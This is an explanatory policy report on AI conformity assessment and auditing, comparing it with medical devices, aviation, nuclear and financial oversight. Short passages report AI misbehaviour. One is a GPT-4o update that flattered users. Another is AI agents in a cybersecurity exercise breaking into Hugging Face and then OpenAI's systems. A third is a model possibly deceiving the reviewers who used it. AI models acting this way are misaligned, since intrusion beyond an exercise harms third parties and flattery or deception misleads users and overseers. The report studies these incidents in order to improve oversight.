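The Medical Devices Regulation shows how long a shortage of certifiers can last. The EU adopted it in 2017, after a scandal over faulty breast implants, and made the rules stricter for manufacturers and for the notified bodies that certify devices. Existing notified bodies had to apply for a new designation, and manufacturers needed new certificates for devices already on sale. The first notified body received its designation in January 2019, about 20 months after the regulation entered into force.

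The number of bodies then grew slowly. A Commission survey in July 2023 covered 39, according to ECA Academy's *Notified Body Survey on Certificates and Applications under the Medical Devices/IVD Regulation*. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *14th NB survey* (2025), part of the same series, counted 51 in March 2025, and its *20th NB survey* (2026) counted 53. These totals include bodies that assess only diagnostic tests, such as blood tests, which have their own regulation.

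Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) shows how far certificates lagged behind applications. The figures are running totals from the association's members, which in 2025 were 41 of the 52 designated bodies. Team-NB estimates that these members handled about four-fifths of the EU total.

| Year | Applications | Certificates | Certificates per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,661 | 180 | 11 |
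| 2021 | 4,666 | 892 | 19 |
| 2022 | 9,615 | 2,439 | 25 |
| 2023 | 14,539 | 4,873 | 34 |
| 2024 | 20,935 | 9,683 | 46 |
| 2025 | 25,978 | 13,953 | 54 |

The gap between applications and certificates widened every year and reached 12,025 in 2025, even though the last column appears to show steady progress. The bodies added 4,270 certificates that year, down from 4,810 in 2024. At the 2025 rate, they would need almost three years to close the gap, even with no new applications. Some of those applications will have been refused or withdrawn, so the actual queue is shorter than the gap.

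Individual manufacturers also wait a long time. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* summarises Commission figures released in August 2025. Assessing both the quality system and the product took 60 per cent of notified bodies 13 to 18 months from when the contract was signed, and took 29 per cent 19 to 24 months. For the quality system alone, 51 per cent took 13 to 18 months and 36 per cent took 6 to 12 months.

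The notified bodies caused only part of the delay. On average, the manufacturer had the file for 58 per cent of the time. Incomplete applications accounted for 39 per cent of refusals, and another 26 per cent concerned devices outside the notified body's designation. Better preparation by manufacturers would therefore have shortened the queue, even with no additional examiners.

As the original deadlines approached, a committee of the European Parliament called a deferral "inevitable", according to Medtech Insight's *European Parliament Calls For Risk-Related Extensions Under MDR And IVDR*. In 2023 the EU adopted Regulation 2023/607, which moved the May 2024 deadline for existing devices to the end of 2027 for the riskiest and the end of 2028 for most others. To benefit, manufacturers had to apply to a notified body by May 2024 and sign a contract with one by that September. The AI Omnibus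 has no such condition, so a provider gets the extra time even if it does not prepare.

The extension kept devices on sale but did not fix the procedure. Amand-Eeckhout (2026) reports for the European Parliament's research service that an official evaluation later found the device rules had caused unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays for patients. More than half of device companies in the EU have cut their product ranges to cope with the rules, according to a consultancy study cited in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued*. The Commission proposed the current reform in December 2025.

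### How far the comparison holds for software

The same notified bodies must assess both the fracture program and the hip implants, and the AI requirements add work to each software file. Unless the reform changes the dates, the AI duties for medical devices will begin in August 2028, between the two final deadlines for existing devices. The notified bodies would then be learning to assess AI during what may be their busiest period.

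The comparison is weaker for other AI systems, most of which never go to a notified body. There also won't be a rush to certify everything already on sale, because the AI Act exempts existing designs until they change significantly, whereas the medical device rules required new certificates even for unchanged products. Probably far fewer biometric systems than medical devices will need assessment, but if only two or three bodies have the right codes, even a few dozen applications could overwhelm them.

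Software is also quicker to test than an implant, since an examiner can run thousands of cases overnight, but faster testing would shorten only the notified body's share of the procedure. In an 18-month procedure divided in the proportions that the Commission's survey found, that share is about seven and a half months. If faster testing halved it, the whole procedure would still take about 14 months, because the company would need as long as before to complete its file. Software makers may have better records than device makers, but many have never prepared a file for a notified body.

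A long wait does more harm to software than to an implant, which may stay the same for years. The maker of the fracture program could finish several new versions in 14 months. It would then have to either hold back the improvements until the assessment ended or ask the body to assess a program that kept changing.

The stadium company may already be late. If its assessment takes 13 to 18 months, as most combined assessments of medical devices do, it should have signed a contract with a notified body between June and early November 2026 to be ready for December 2, 2027. A newly designated body with few clients could be much faster. The Act lets authorities waive the assessment temporarily only for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life and health, and a shortage of certifiers is not one of them. Without a certificate, therefore, the company could not lawfully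 sell a new program to any club.

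## Keeping an assessment valid as the system changes

A certificate for the stadium program can last four years. Long before then, the company will probably have retrained the model, and the clubs will have bought new cameras and added names to their lists. Each change makes the examiner's conclusions less likely to hold for the program in use.

### Why findings expire

The most obvious reason an assessment stops being valid is that the developer releases a new version of the model. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, so an audit report finished the day before would already have been out of date. OpenAI expected the effect to be subtle and did not announce the update. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. According to the company, the update had done well in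 automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery.

Behaviour can also change while the model stays the same. In May 2025, an unauthorised edit to the written instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok made it bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. New tools and new users can change a system's behaviour too, for example when a bank's chatbot gains access to customers' accounts.

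*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model that stays fixed can gradually become less accurate as patients, clinical practice and measuring conditions change. Fibresolve, an American program, looks in chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised it in 2024 but warned in its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* that the results might not hold for modern scanners, because the test scans dated from 2005 to 2018. Doctors had also changed how they diagnose such diseases, so the diagnoses treated as correct in the test data might also be out of date. The FDA therefore required the maker to study modern scans after the program went on sale.

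There are four main ways to keep a finding current:

| Remedy | What triggers a check | Work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-approval | A "substantial modification" of the system | A new conformity assessment | Discourages improvements |
| Changes approved in advance | A change listed in an approved plan | The maker's own tests, under an agreed protocol | Covers only changes the maker foresaw |
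| Scheduled re-testing | The calendar | A repeat of some or all of the tests | Misses what happens between tests |
| Continuous monitoring | A breach of a condition attached to the finding | Constant automated checks, and people to review the alerts | Nobody has agreed how large a change matters |

### Re-approval after a substantial modification

The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the stadium company started selling its program to shops to recognise shoplifters, that would clearly be a new purpose. Retraining the model on another million faces is harder to classify, because the company may not know whether the change affects compliance until it has tested the new version. The company also has a reason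 to conclude that compliance is unaffected, since it would then avoid a new assessment.

Re-approval is the most thorough remedy, but Freyer and colleagues, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, report that the burden often leads manufacturers to sell medical AI with a fixed model. The certificate then still matches the software, but the software slowly becomes less accurate. New patients or scanners do not trigger a new assessment, because only changes to the system count.

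### Changes approved in advance

The AI Act makes an exception for changes that the provider defined in advance and documented at the first assessment. But it does not specify how much detail the provider must give, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out. The most developed model is American. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, sets out three parts:

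- a *description of modifications*, which lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve
- a *modification protocol*, which covers how the maker will collect data, retrain, test and release the change, with pass marks fixed in advance
- an *impact assessment*, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will limit the risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out the planned changes without a new application. In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, software sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The maker may retrain it to reduce false alarms, as planned. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new application to advertise that ability. In another example, the maker of ventilator software carries out a planned change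 but checks it against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, which also requires a new application.

Fibresolve, a device made by Imvaria, is one example. On November 7, the FDA (2025) cleared a plan that allows Imvaria to change the model's architecture, add training data, and add inputs such as the patient's age. Version 2 combines the scan with the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. Several members of the research team work for Imvaria.

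| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom the program flagged (of 83) | 34 (41.0%) | 37 (44.6%) |
| Patients without it whom the program did not flag (of 217) | 188 (86.6%) | 191 (88.0%) |

To pass, version 2 had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse on either measure. For patients with the disease, the difference was +3.6 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.2 to +9.1. The whole interval is well above −10, so version 2 passed. The interval also includes zero, so the study does not show that version 2 is better.

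A margin of 10 points is generous. If a maker compared each version only with the last, several updates could each lose a few points and still pass. Fibresolve must also meet fixed minimums of 30 per cent on the first measure and 80 per cent on the second, which limit the total loss.

A bigger problem is that the comparison used the same 300 patients whose scans the FDA had described as possibly out of date. The comparison is good evidence that the update did not make the program much worse on old scans, but it is little evidence of how either version performs on a scanner bought last year. Each reuse of the same patients also gives developers another chance to tune the software to them, even unintentionally. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not a new independent validation. A change plan therefore works much better for new software than for new conditions, for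 which the FDA still needs the study of modern scans.

Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 had such a plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Freyer and colleagues say that makers of innovative systems often cannot foresee the changes they will want. A plan can also list the right change but specify the wrong tests for it. OpenAI could have listed "retraining on user feedback" in advance, but its April 2025 update would probably still have passed if the protocol had no test for flattery.

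### Testing by the calendar or all the time

Scheduled re-testing, such as New York City's yearly bias audits and AIUC-1's quarterly tests, avoids the need to decide whether a change is important. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day, it will last on average six months before the next yearly test, or about six weeks before the next quarterly one. Scheduled tests may miss short-lived faults altogether. A quarterly test would probably have missed the flattering version of GPT-4o, which was in use for only a few days.

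Brundage and colleagues propose timing audits of each part of a company according to how quickly that part changes. Auditors would examine slow-changing areas such as governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Automated tools would monitor the fastest-changing parts, such as a model's settings and its responses to customers' software.

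Each finding would also depend on stated conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system. If one of these conditions no longer held, the finding would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor had reviewed the change. Brundage and colleagues note that aviation and information security already use versions of this idea. An aviation organisation has to apply to amend its certificate if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

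Some conditions are easy to check. Comparing digital fingerprints of the model and its instructions would have revealed the GPT-4o update on its first day. But this check would also flag a corrected spelling mistake, and if findings lapse every week, customers will start ignoring them. Companies might also delay urgent security fixes to keep their certificates. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting, but acknowledge there is no agreement on how large a change should require recertification.

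A condition based on performance can be more selective. Suppose the fracture program normally finds 90 per cent of fractures, and radiologists check 200 confirmed fractures every month. On average, the program will have missed 20 of them. The certificate could require a review whenever it misses 30 or more:

- if the program still finds 90 per cent, chance alone will cause a false alarm in about 1.7 per cent of months, or once every five years
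- if it now finds only 80 per cent, the check will detect the decline in about 97 per cent of months

Tracking 50 separate measures of this kind, however, would produce a false alarm in more than half of all months, so somebody has to choose the few that matter most. The check also cannot detect a fault that nobody thought to measure.

### Accidents and complaints as triggers

Post-market monitoring, in which the provider keeps watching a system in use, can reveal such faults. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must also report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure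 the cause.

An incident report does not by itself suspend a certificate, so somebody has to connect the incident to the original finding. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers how they will track harmful events for each update, notice worse results in one group of patients, and count wrong diagnoses that are not serious enough to report. It also asks whether they have a plan for returning to an earlier version. If complaints double after version 7, a maker that records the version with every complaint will know to examine that update.

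Incidents are a poor trigger for retesting when victims cannot see the harm. A patient whose fracture a diagnostic program missed may come back in pain, but a woman whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects usually learns only that she did not get the job. Hiring tools therefore need scheduled tests even if nobody complains.

### METR's review of the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity exercise broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, examine what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a rare public account of an outside review of such an incident.

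OpenAI first offered METR two days on its premises, starting on July 29. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, the company invited the team back twice, for a total of six days, and METR published its report on August 26. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 records of individual agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it used a broader search and supplied 1,196 records, including some from the earlier set. METR revised its report significantly after each return visit. If the team had stopped after two days, its report would have relied on a much smaller sample chosen by OpenAI.

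The reviewers also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. It could not search the company's systems directly or query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

This was enough for METR to conclude that about 700 agents took part in the attack, and that roughly 95 per cent of them ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. To check whether its records were complete, the team picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had sent it. It estimated that the agents in its records had sent well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

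The agreement limited the review to seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, and to events between June 26 and July 13. The review did not cover the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards worked, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would be effective. An auditor who had approved OpenAI's safety practices in June could justify withdrawing that approval on the basis of METR's report, but would need answers on the omitted topics to renew it.

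The amount of material was another limit. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, because auditors mainly need access to people. The METR team handled the volume by having GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. The model made mistakes that the team sometimes did not notice for a while, and METR could not rule out that it had been deceptive, especially because it was one of the two models under investigation.

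OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but METR could describe the terms of the review and state whether important redactions remained unexplained. METR found no such redactions. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders affected some judgement calls in the drafting, although it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the terms "extremely restrictive". The commenter wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes, with this required by law if necessary.

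A company should not set the questions for an inquiry into its own accident, but METR has a good argument for starting with a narrow investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a full investigation, including the causes in training, could take weeks or months, while a narrower one can give the public basic facts sooner. The narrow investigation does little harm as long as the full one follows.

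### How often to check

Checking too often wastes money, and checking too rarely leaves people relying on findings that are no longer true. A simple model shows how to balance the two. Suppose that one harmful change occurs each year and does harm worth *H* dollars for every year that it goes unnoticed. If each check costs *C* dollars and there are *n* evenly spaced checks a year, the change lasts 1/(2*n*) years on average:

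- yearly cost = *n* × *C* + *H* / (2*n*)
- cheapest number of checks = √(*H* / (2*C*))

If *H* is $1 million and each check is an automated test with some human review, costing $20,000, the best number of checks is five a year. The total is then $200,000, compared with $520,000 for one check a year and about $282,000 for twelve. If each check is instead a level-one audit costing $300,000, the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate, the best number is about one a year. This supports their proposal to combine frequent cheap tests with occasional thorough audits.

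The model assumes that every check finds the fault and that harm builds up steadily. It does not apply to an AI system that could help cause a disaster on its first day in use. Such a system needs a check before release, even if the last audit was recent.

It also assumes that whoever chooses the schedule bears all the harm. The auditee usually pays for the checks, while patients, job applicants or the public suffer much of the harm. A company that bears only a quarter of the harm would minimise its own costs by checking half as often as it should. Regulators therefore have good reason to set a minimum frequency.

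## Government examiners, private auditors and company delegates

A government official, a private firm or even an employee of the company under examination could carry out the checks. The choice determines who holds the evidence, who signs the finding, and who is accountable if it is wrong.

| Arrangement | Who holds the evidence | Who signs | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff acting for the regulator (US aviation) | The manufacturer | A company engineer for each delegated finding; the regulator for the whole aircraft | Mainly the manufacturer |
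| Government inspectors on site (US nuclear power) | The plant operator; the regulator keeps its own reports | The regulator | The operator, under its licence |
| Private evaluators on site (proposed for AI) | The AI company | The evaluator | Unsettled |
| Government testing institutes (UK and US) | The institute has its test results; the company has the rest | The institute, if it publishes | The company |
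| Industry-funded standards body (proposed for AI) | The companies; the body has its test results | The body | Unsettled |
| Licensed private verifiers (bill in Congress) | The developer and the verifier | The verifier's lead partner | The developer; the verifier can lose its licence |

### Company staff who sign for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. Since 2009 Boeing has held an Organization Designation Authorization, under which a unit of its engineers acts on the FAA's behalf. The FAA used to appoint such engineers individually, but under this authorization Boeing selected them. Boeing writes certification plans, each listing some of the requirements and explaining how the company will show that the aircraft meets them. The FAA decides which plans to examine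 itself. For the others, an engineer in the unit reviews the evidence and signs a finding of compliance for the FAA. The FAA then signs the certificate for the whole aircraft.

By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing's unit, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA at first kept the safety assessment for MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command, but later delegated that too. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and in both the 2018 and 2019 crashes it acted on false readings.

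An international team of aviation regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, and that there were signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegates. In September 2020, the House Transportation Committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four delegates knew this and did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of delegates reported undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

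An advisory committee to the Transportation Secretary defended delegation in January 2020. It considered the certification system effective and a large part of why flying is so safe. A manufacturer's engineers know the design better than any official could, and delegating routine work leaves the FAA free to study what is new or dangerous. But delegation only works if the FAA can tell which parts are routine. MCAS looked fairly minor to engineers working from an outdated description, and the company that could have corrected them also employed the delegates.

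Congress kept delegation and tried to protect the delegates. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, the FAA approves each new company delegate and assigns advisers whom delegates can contact directly. Supervisors who pressure delegates face civil penalties. Before delegating findings on critical design features, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but managers could still retaliate through pay and the order of layoffs.

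In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to deceive the FAA. The FAA itself was largely safe from lawsuits because the Supreme Court had barred damages claims over how the agency chooses to check aircraft, in a 1984 case about a fire on a Varig airliner.

Makers of hiring software in the EU have even more freedom than Boeing had, because no authority approves the person who signs their self-assessments. If a government delegated compliance findings to an AI company's safety team, it should copy at least the 2020 safeguards. These might still be too weak for staff whose shares gain value when a model launches on time.

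### Inspectors with a desk at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants, has stationed *resident inspectors* at them since the late 1970s. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, attend planning meetings, watch tests and walk through the plant to compare the equipment with the paperwork. They are usually the first officials on the scene when something goes wrong. Specialists from regional offices visit to examine subjects such as radiation protection.

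Federal rules require the operator to give NRC inspectors an office and "unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. An inspector cannot order a shutdown, but reports to a commission that can. The NRC normally limits a posting to seven years so that inspectors do not adopt the plant managers' point of view.

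A resident inspector sees the plant when nobody has prepared for a visit, and can notice problems that a yearly audit would miss. But people can get used to what they see every day. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a lining about a centimetre thick. The NRC's review found that its staff had known about some of the symptoms, such as filters clogged with rust, but had not worked out the cause. Visiting specialists can partly remedy this because they are not used to the plant.

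### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access" (Rubio-Licht, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, 2026). A few days later more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which welcomed the idea and listed five conditions covering independence, variety of expertise, transparency, protection from retaliation, and access.

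| | Resident nuclear inspectors | Embedded AI evaluators under the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | The regulator | Several outside organisations at each company |
| Basis for access | Federal regulation | The company's agreement |
| Extent of access | The same as regular plant employees | The same as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, except for customers' data |
| Publication | The regulator publishes inspection reports | Evaluators publish, after a time-limited redaction process |
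| Protection from retaliation | A government salary | Limits on lawsuits, and funding that continues after unwelcome findings |
| Longest stay | Normally seven years | No limit |

With the generous access in the letter, METR would not have had to wait for OpenAI's invitations during its review of the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators could also speak directly to a company's board. Anthropic has proposed something similar in its policy framework, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes. Under that proposal, evaluators would read the unredacted risk report, then publish their view of its reasoning and of whether the redactions were appropriate. Illinois auditors have no duty to comment on a developer's redactions.

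The main weakness of a voluntary agreement is that the company can end it. An operator that locked out an NRC inspector would be breaking federal rules, while an AI company that cancelled an evaluator's pass might face only bad publicity. The signatories acknowledge this by asking for their conditions to be "standardized, codified, and enforced". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who signed the letter, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools, such as a requirement that companies fix the faults testers find.

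*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives also object that the evaluators are too close to the companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to a researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that the researcher joined the board after the investigation had ended, and that METR takes no funding from the leading AI companies. Others in the field told Curi that the field has always been small and that former employees of these companies are well suited to the work.

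Both sides have a point, which is why the missing time limit matters. But rotation is harder in AI than in nuclear power, because an evaluator who moves from OpenAI to Google knows a direct competitor's secrets. A gap of several months between postings would reduce that risk but keep scarce experts idle.

### Government testing institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) focus on national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. The UK institute also studies how easily attackers can get past a model's safeguards and whether a model could escape human control.

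Companies give both institutes access to their models under voluntary agreements, such as those that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024. Neither institute can require a company to provide access. The British institute says that it is not a regulator, does not declare systems safe, and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

The institutes publish selectively. In late 2024 they issued joint results for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers bypassed the built-in safeguards in most of their attempts, but the model was already on sale, and the institutes did not say whether it should have been. In 2025 CAISI published a critical evaluation of China's DeepSeek models, for which it did not need permission because anyone could download them.

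The best reason to use government testers is that they can see classified information. A private tester may be unable to judge whether a model's advice on building a weapon would work, and a government may not want to tell them. Government testers also do not depend on the AI company for their next contract.

The best argument against government examiners is that politicians can interfere with their work. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned after about three months. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. Fixed terms for officials are the usual defence, but they may not be enough. In June 2025 President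 Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, years before his term ended.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, would give CAISI a statutory basis for only three years. CAISI could not publish information that a company had shared with it unless the company agreed, and no government could use that information to regulate the activity concerned. These protections would probably persuade companies to share more and would suit a research laboratory, but they would make CAISI nearly useless for compliance testing. If its testers learned from a company's files that a safeguard did not work, no regulator could act on that information. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead create a federal programme to evaluate AI risks, according to PYMNTS's *Senators to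 Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Provide Federal Oversight of AI Risks* (2025).

### A self-regulator for AI companies

American stockbrokers have to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body funded by its members. FINRA writes rules, examines members and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

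Demis Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026) proposed a similar body for the most capable AI models. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, one of the companies the body would examine. The industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, companies would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous abilities and signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests so that companies could not train their models to pass them.

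This plan could start quickly and pay enough to attract good staff. It also suits the White House, which wants the companies to reach a consensus themselves, an official told Curi. But 30 days is only long enough for the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels, since the second takes months.

FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn cites a former enforcement chief who said some large brokers find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokers "restricted", but did not use it in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises firms in securities lawsuits, counted at least 13 brokers that seemed to deserve the label.

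Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, consider a FINRA-style body workable but want to split its functions. Defining what "safe" means would be funded only from outside the industry. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest organisations would run the tests. Companies would commit money and access to their models together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy are also concerned that a body with early access to every leading company's models would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, a problem with no parallel in stockbroking.

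Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had considered a partnership with the government, but it stalled. By September, they were reportedly planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would operate without government oversight, according to *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Critics had found government oversight the most reassuring part of FINRA. The new authority would set qualifications for outside auditors and might take over tests that CAISI now performs.

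A broker that dislikes FINRA's rules cannot leave and keep trading with the public, and the SEC can overrule FINRA if it is too lenient. Without compulsory membership or a supervisor, the new authority would be more like a trade association with a laboratory, though it could still produce useful tests. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Kahn, accepts a voluntary start but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" to mandatory rules, and independent audits of whether companies meet them.

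### An aviation-style regime and a market for regulators

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei proposes that a qualified third party test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The examiner would be either a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The test would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the model's release. Amodei compares this to the FAA, which lets company staff sign off on the government's behalf, but he would not allow that for AI.

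Only this power to block gives a company a strong reason to fix a fault it would prefer to ignore. The power could also be abused, because an administration could hold up the models of a company it disliked. Amodei proposes limiting it to the four risks and adding protections against favouritism. Those protections would need to include a quick appeal to a court, since a model may be obsolete by the time a company has waited a year for a hearing.

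*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes the private version of Amodei's plan. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that propose ways to achieve it. Each AI company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The government checks the results and takes away the licences of regulators that fail. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better and cheaper methods than a ministry could, and private firms can pay enough to hire people who understand the technology.

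An obvious objection is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark's reply is that a lenient regulator will miss the government's target and lose its licence. This is convincing for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to compare. It is much less convincing for catastrophes. Suppose that a good regulator's clients have a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each year, and a bad one's clients have a 2 per cent chance. The probability of five years without a disaster is:

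- good regulator: 0.995⁵ ≈ 98 per cent
- bad regulator: 0.98⁵ ≈ 90 per cent

The government would therefore usually see two clean records. To tell the regulators apart, it would need its own experts to inspect their methods or repeat some of their tests.

*Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, by the American nonprofit Fathom, proposes a voluntary scheme in which governments authorise *independent verification organisations* (IVOs) to write technical criteria and certify companies that meet them. To persuade companies to take part, a state could give certified ones some protection from lawsuits. Fathom argues that experts can revise criteria faster than legislators can and that safer companies would win more customers. It sponsored the California bill that led to that state's voluntary scheme.

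The legal protection is the most questionable part. If a certified chatbot injured someone because of a fault the verifier missed, the victim might lose the right to compensation, and the company would have less reason to look for faults after certification. A milder version would let the company use its certificate as evidence of reasonable care, while the victim could argue that the examination was poor.

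### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill now before Congress, combines several of these ideas. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license IVOs and set minimum requirements for their work. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would have to hire an IVO. A lower tier of developers would need only a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois.

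A verifier would assess the company's safety framework, its management and its handling of the risks it had found, including the risks of models that only its own staff use. It would report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften a draft first. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would respond, and the verifier would have another seven to judge the response. The company and the verifier would both keep the unredacted report and supporting material for at least five years. Federal officials could see all of it on request, a power Illinois officials do not have.

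A private verifier that found an "imminent catastrophic risk" would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model, initially for up to 45 days, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Embedded evaluators have no such link to a government power to stop a model.

OpenAI supports the bill, according to Rubio-Licht. The bill would give verifiers timely access to people, systems and records on request. Rubio-Licht describes it as requiring companies to embed outside evaluators, but the text does not require companies to give verifiers a permanent place inside. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit rules on catastrophic risk, so it could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one takes place. It was still in committee as of September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

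Verifiers would apply an odd standard, under which a company's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that could show $100 billion in benefits might justify a 1 per cent chance of a $5 trillion disaster, because the expected loss would be only $50 billion. Safety specialists would also have to estimate economic benefits, which the developer knows more about than they do.

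The bill gives verifiers strong protection from liability for their mistakes. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, people could sue them only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove the misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". There is a reasonable argument for some protection. If a verifier earns $1 million from an assessment and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of owing $1 billion, its expected liability equals its whole fee. Few firms would accept such work, and insurers might refuse to cover it.

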